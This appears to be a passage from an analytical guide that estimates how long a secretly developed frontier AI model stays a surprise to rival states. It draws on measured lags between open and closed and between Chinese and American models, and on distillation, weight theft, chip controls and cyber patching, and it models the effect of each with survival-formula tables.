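- How much better might an unreleased model be? In the cases above, developers had stronger models in use for at least weeks before the public knew.
- How much would the result change with the owner's best software and a large computing budget?
- How much computing power does the owner have, and how far ahead could its methods plausibly be? This sets a rough maximum.

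The range of estimates will often be wide, but an adversary doesn't always need to narrow it. METR could not say whether Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270, but it used other evidence to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. Identification is good enough for planning when every level in the range would lead to the same decision. If the bottom of the range would justify only monitoring and the top an emergency programme, the capability is still effectively concealed, even if its name and data centre have been in the newspapers for months.

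The analyst should therefore estimate two rates for an AI project, one for how quickly outsiders learn that a model exists and a lower one for how quickly they learn how strong it is. A leak like the one about Mythos counts fully towards the first rate but only slightly towards the second. An independent test of the released model counts towards both, but only for that model, and the time taken to learn the system's strength must be counted from zero again whenever the owner starts using a better one.

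## Step eight: estimating how long an AI surprise lasts

An AI surprise can end even if nobody detects the concealed model, because a rival may build an equally strong one. The rival then knows what such a model can do and can plan on the assumption that others have one. Step two treated independent discovery as one of several yearly risks. For AI it makes more sense to treat it as a deadline, because several developers are pursuing the same goal by similar methods and testers have measured how many months separate them.

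A rival that has built an equal model can still be surprised by when and how the other side uses its own. Britain and Germany both knew how to jam radar with foil in 1942, yet Britain's first use of it, over Hamburg, still caught the Germans unprepared.

### How far behind rivals are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured the lag between the two for Epoch AI in May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. Open models were four months behind on average.

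This comparison was lenient because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher outright. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports that suspicion. It covers 17 tests and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of the difference may arise because testers often keep private questions secret by using outside companies to run open models, some of which run them badly.

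For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed AI models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

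Other comparisons are between countries. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
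| Open and closed models, many tests | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter comparison |
| Open and closed models, public tests | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, private tests | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tests | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

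Seven months is a reasonable starting estimate of how long a leading Chinese developer takes to match an American one. The private tests suggest the lag may be somewhat longer, since developers have less chance to prepare for them.

### Why an unreleased model may have a longer lead

All these lags are measured from one release to another, but a surprise begins when the owner first has a usable model. Suppose the owner uses a model for three months before releasing it. Seven months after that release, a rival releases an equally good model that it has already used for one month. The rival caught up nine months after the owner's first use, although the releases are only seven months apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, because American developers often hold their best models back while Chinese ones tend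 to release theirs quickly.

The lags also describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was as strong as the follower is today, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present strength. The owner of a new secret wants the forward-looking figure, but nobody can measure it until the rival has caught up.

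The two were far apart in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the models of the previous winter, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In July, British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never took control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

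By October, CAISI had rated another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open model at cyber tasks so far and found that it could build complete exploits, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Part of the gap that opened in April therefore seems to have closed within about six months, though these results may come from different tests.

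A model that nobody outside its developer can use should keep its lead longer than a released one, because rivals cannot train on its answers and may not know that such a model is possible. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Copying from American models closes roughly half of that gap. If the estimate is right, a secret American model could stay ahead for over a year, compared with about seven months for a released one.

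The error can also go the other way. A rival government may have an unreleased model of its own, in which case its published models make it look further behind than it is.

### What shortens a lead

A rival can save time by stealing a model or its methods, training on its outputs, or hiring people who helped build it.

| Route | What the rival still has to do | Works against an unreleased model? |
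|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | Find enough chips and rebuild the developer's software | Yes |
| Stealing the methods | Train a model, which takes perhaps three months | Yes |
| Training on the outputs | Collect the outputs and do its own further training | Only if it can get access |
| Hiring staff | Repeat some experiments and train a model | Yes |

A rival that steals a model's weights ends the lead almost at once, but one that steals only the methods still has to train its own model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Rivals can also work out methods from hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

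Researchers leave the leading companies for smaller ones, taking their knowledge with them, but the leading companies can also pay more and hire the best people away. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared knowledge could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A state willing to recruit secretly might gain more, as China apparently did with the former ASML engineers working on its chip machine.

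The route with the most evidence is training on a rival model's outputs, which developers call distillation. Toner (2026) defined it for a US Senate committee as prompting one model to produce training data for another. She cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes published work on copying models without being noticed, much of it by researchers with ties to the Chinese armed forces and defence industry.

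Sources disagree about how much time distillation saves. Epoch AI thinks it can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from later training, in which the model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also finds that the reported campaigns had very mixed benefits. IFP's figure of six and a half months may therefore be too high, and it rests on little evidence.

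### What could lengthen a lead

Defences against copying are one possibility. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence, measured by the company itself, that new measures cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, while about 4 billion were enough to copy much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability into smaller models. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, and a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion. If around 4 billion tokens are also enough to copy newer models, only the larger cut would slow copying much.

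The defences mainly hide a model's private reasoning. ChinaTalk notes that customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and that rivals can train on both. They can also check whether the code works.

Scarce chips may have a stronger effect. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that tighter American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly delayed its releases. It suggested that the lag could grow to about nine months. This estimate comes from the trade press, but it is plausible given IFP's calculation.

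AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen a lead much further. A developer with the best models and the most chips could run many copies of them as researchers and finish its next model sooner. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the speedup so far to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

Some signs suggest that the leaders are pulling away. The lag on private tests has grown since January 2025, and the average lag on Epoch AI's index, which was three months for 2023 to October 2025, has since risen to four. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But chip shortages could explain all of this, and the lag on private tests started growing when models were much worse at research than they are now.

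The evidence against a large effect so far is at least as good. The cyber lag shrank between 2025 and June 2026. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's on Mythos, described in step seven, suggest that neither model could replace human researchers. AI research is also largely programming, the skill that Chinese developers seem to have copied most and the one in which ChinaTalk thinks they are closest to the Americans.

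If AI does speed up research, the lead in months may grow or stay the same, depending on whether the rival gets the same boost. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead when AI doubles the speed of its research. If the rival's research stays at the old speed, the rival will be 24 months of work behind after 17 months. If the rival gets the same boost seven months later, it stays seven months behind, but those months contain as much progress as 14 months did before. The surprise is then larger but lasts no longer. A long catch-up time is therefore most plausible when the rival lacks the chips to run many AI researchers of its own.

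### A worked estimate

If a developer secretly begins using a much stronger model, outsiders might learn its strength through leaks, spies or an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. As an illustration, suppose this happens at a rate of 8% a month, or 0.96 a year, which lies between the two rates that step seven used for identifying an AI project, 0.45 and 3. By the survival formula, the median time until outsiders know the model's strength is then 0.693/0.08, or 8.7 months.

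The surprise ends at that point or when rivals catch up, whichever comes first. The table shows the chance that the surprise is still intact if rivals catch up in seven months, as recent lags suggest, or in 24 months, as they might if AI greatly speeds up the owner's research but not theirs.

| Months since first use | Rivals catch up in 7 months | Rivals catch up in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 79% |
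| 6 | 62% | 62% |
| 7 | 0% | 57% |
| 12 | 0% | 38% |
| Just before 24 | 0% | 15% |

In the seven-month case, the surprise has a better than even chance of lasting until rivals catch up. In the 24-month case, outsiders will probably learn the model's strength long before rivals can match it.

### Which input matters most

If the rate of exposure is λ a month and rivals catch up after T months, the average length of the surprise is

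[1 − exp(−λT)]/λ

| Monthly rate of exposure | Catch-up in 4 months | 7 months | 14 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.7 | 6.1 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| 8% | 3.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| 16% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

At today's lags, the catch-up time matters most. If the exposure rate is 8% a month and rivals catch up in seven months, the average surprise lasts 5.4 months. Halving the exposure rate would lengthen it to 6.1 months, while giving rivals two more months to catch up would lengthen it to 6.4. Doubling the catch-up time to 14 months would lengthen it to 8.4 months. With the original catch-up time, even perfect secrecy could not extend the surprise beyond seven months, because rivals would have caught up by then.

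When rivals need 24 months to catch up, the rate of exposure affects the average more than the catch-up time does. Doubling the catch-up time to 48 months adds only 1.6 months to the average, while halving the rate of exposure adds almost five. At an exposure rate of 8% a month, small percentage changes in either input have the same size of effect when rivals need about 16 months to catch up.

Theft of the weights affects both inputs, because a thief who can run the model learns its strength and also catches up. The simplest way to avoid counting theft twice is to include it only in the rate of exposure. If theft raises that rate from 8% to 10% a month, the chance of the surprise lasting six months falls from 62% to 55%.

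The catch-up time is also the harder input to estimate, so the analyst should use more than one value. For example, the analyst could treat 4, 7 and 14 months as equally likely, which spans the range Epoch AI found for Chinese models. The surprise then has a 41% chance of lasting six months and a 13% chance of lasting twelve. Using seven months alone would give 62% and zero, which overstates the chance of lasting six months and wrongly rules out a surprise longer than seven.

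### Adding acceptance and countermeasures

The rival's leaders still have to believe their analysts, which takes a median of two months (step four). With this delay included, the chance that the leaders have not yet accepted the model's strength after six months is 73% rather than 62%. If catching up takes 24 months, the chance at twelve months is 45% rather than 38%. The delay should not extend the seven-month deadline, because leaders need little persuading that a capability is possible once their own developers have it.

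Leaders can also accept too early that a rival has a hidden capability. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up or winning, even though China has consistently trailed in tests, partly because DeepSeek's success in 2025 made them suspect a hidden advantage. Leaders with that suspicion may respond to a secret model that doesn't exist. The analyst should ask what they already fear before choosing a delay.

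How much defenders gain by accepting the danger depends on the capability. If the model is very good at breaking into computers, they can look for the flaws it would use and fix them, which reduces the owner's advantage even if they have no equal model. They have nothing to patch when the advantage comes from AI that speeds up the owner's own research. In that case they can increase their own efforts, try to steal the model, or resort to sabotage, but otherwise the advantage lasts until they catch up.

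The next table shows the chance that the owner still has most of its advantage. It assumes that acceptance takes two months, that patching takes three, and that the owner doesn't use the cyber capability in the meantime. The three months are a guess, and slow defenders would need longer. A rival that catches up starts patching straight away, since it can find the flaws with its own model.

| Months since first use | Cyber, catch-up in 7 months | Research, catch-up in 7 months | Cyber, catch-up in 24 months | Research, catch-up in 24 months |
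|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 73% | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 100% |

Secrecy therefore matters a great deal for a cyber capability with a long lead, because adversaries start patching once they discover it. For a research advantage, secrecy mainly delays when rivals start trying harder. If they respond to the discovery by moving staff and chips into a crash programme, they would catch up sooner, and the 100% would be too high.

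The cyber figures could be wrong in either direction. Patching removes particular flaws but not the model's ability to find new ones, so an owner that finds them faster than defenders can fix them keeps some of its advantage. But defenders may have started early. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models see early what everyone will soon be able to do. They need five months, two for acceptance and three for patching, so a seven-month lag is long enough but a four-month lag is not.

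### Signs that should change the estimate

The estimate should change when new evidence affects one of its inputs, but a striking headline may affect fewer inputs than it seems to. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in a test of building web pages, although American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. A week later, the British and American testers found it well behind on cyberattacks. An analyst who had cut the catch-up time for every capability on the day of the release would have been wrong about cyberattacks, the capability governments feared most.

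| Sign | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent testers find a rival's model level with the owner's on private tests | Bring the catch-up date forward, but only for the capability they tested |
| The owner discovers that someone has stolen its weights | Treat the surprise as over for that rival once it has enough chips to run the model |
| Rivals fall further behind after a developer blocks copying | Move the catch-up date back; a drop in copied data alone is weaker evidence |
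| A rival loses access to rented chips or postpones its releases | Move the catch-up date back, unless the rival may be keeping its models for itself |
| A rival stops publishing its best models | Widen the range of catch-up times in both directions |
| The lag in months holds steady while the gap in test scores grows | Consider whether AI is speeding up research, and expect a larger surprise |
| Software makers suddenly fix an unusual number of serious flaws | Assume that somebody has accepted the cyber danger, and shorten the countermeasure time |
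| The owner starts using a stronger model | Start the estimate again for that model |

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If five months pass and no rival has matched the model, the analyst who thought 4, 7 and 14 months equally likely can rule out 4 months, and the other two remain equally likely. If outsiders have not already learned the model's strength in some other way, the surprise has a 31% chance of lasting another six months.
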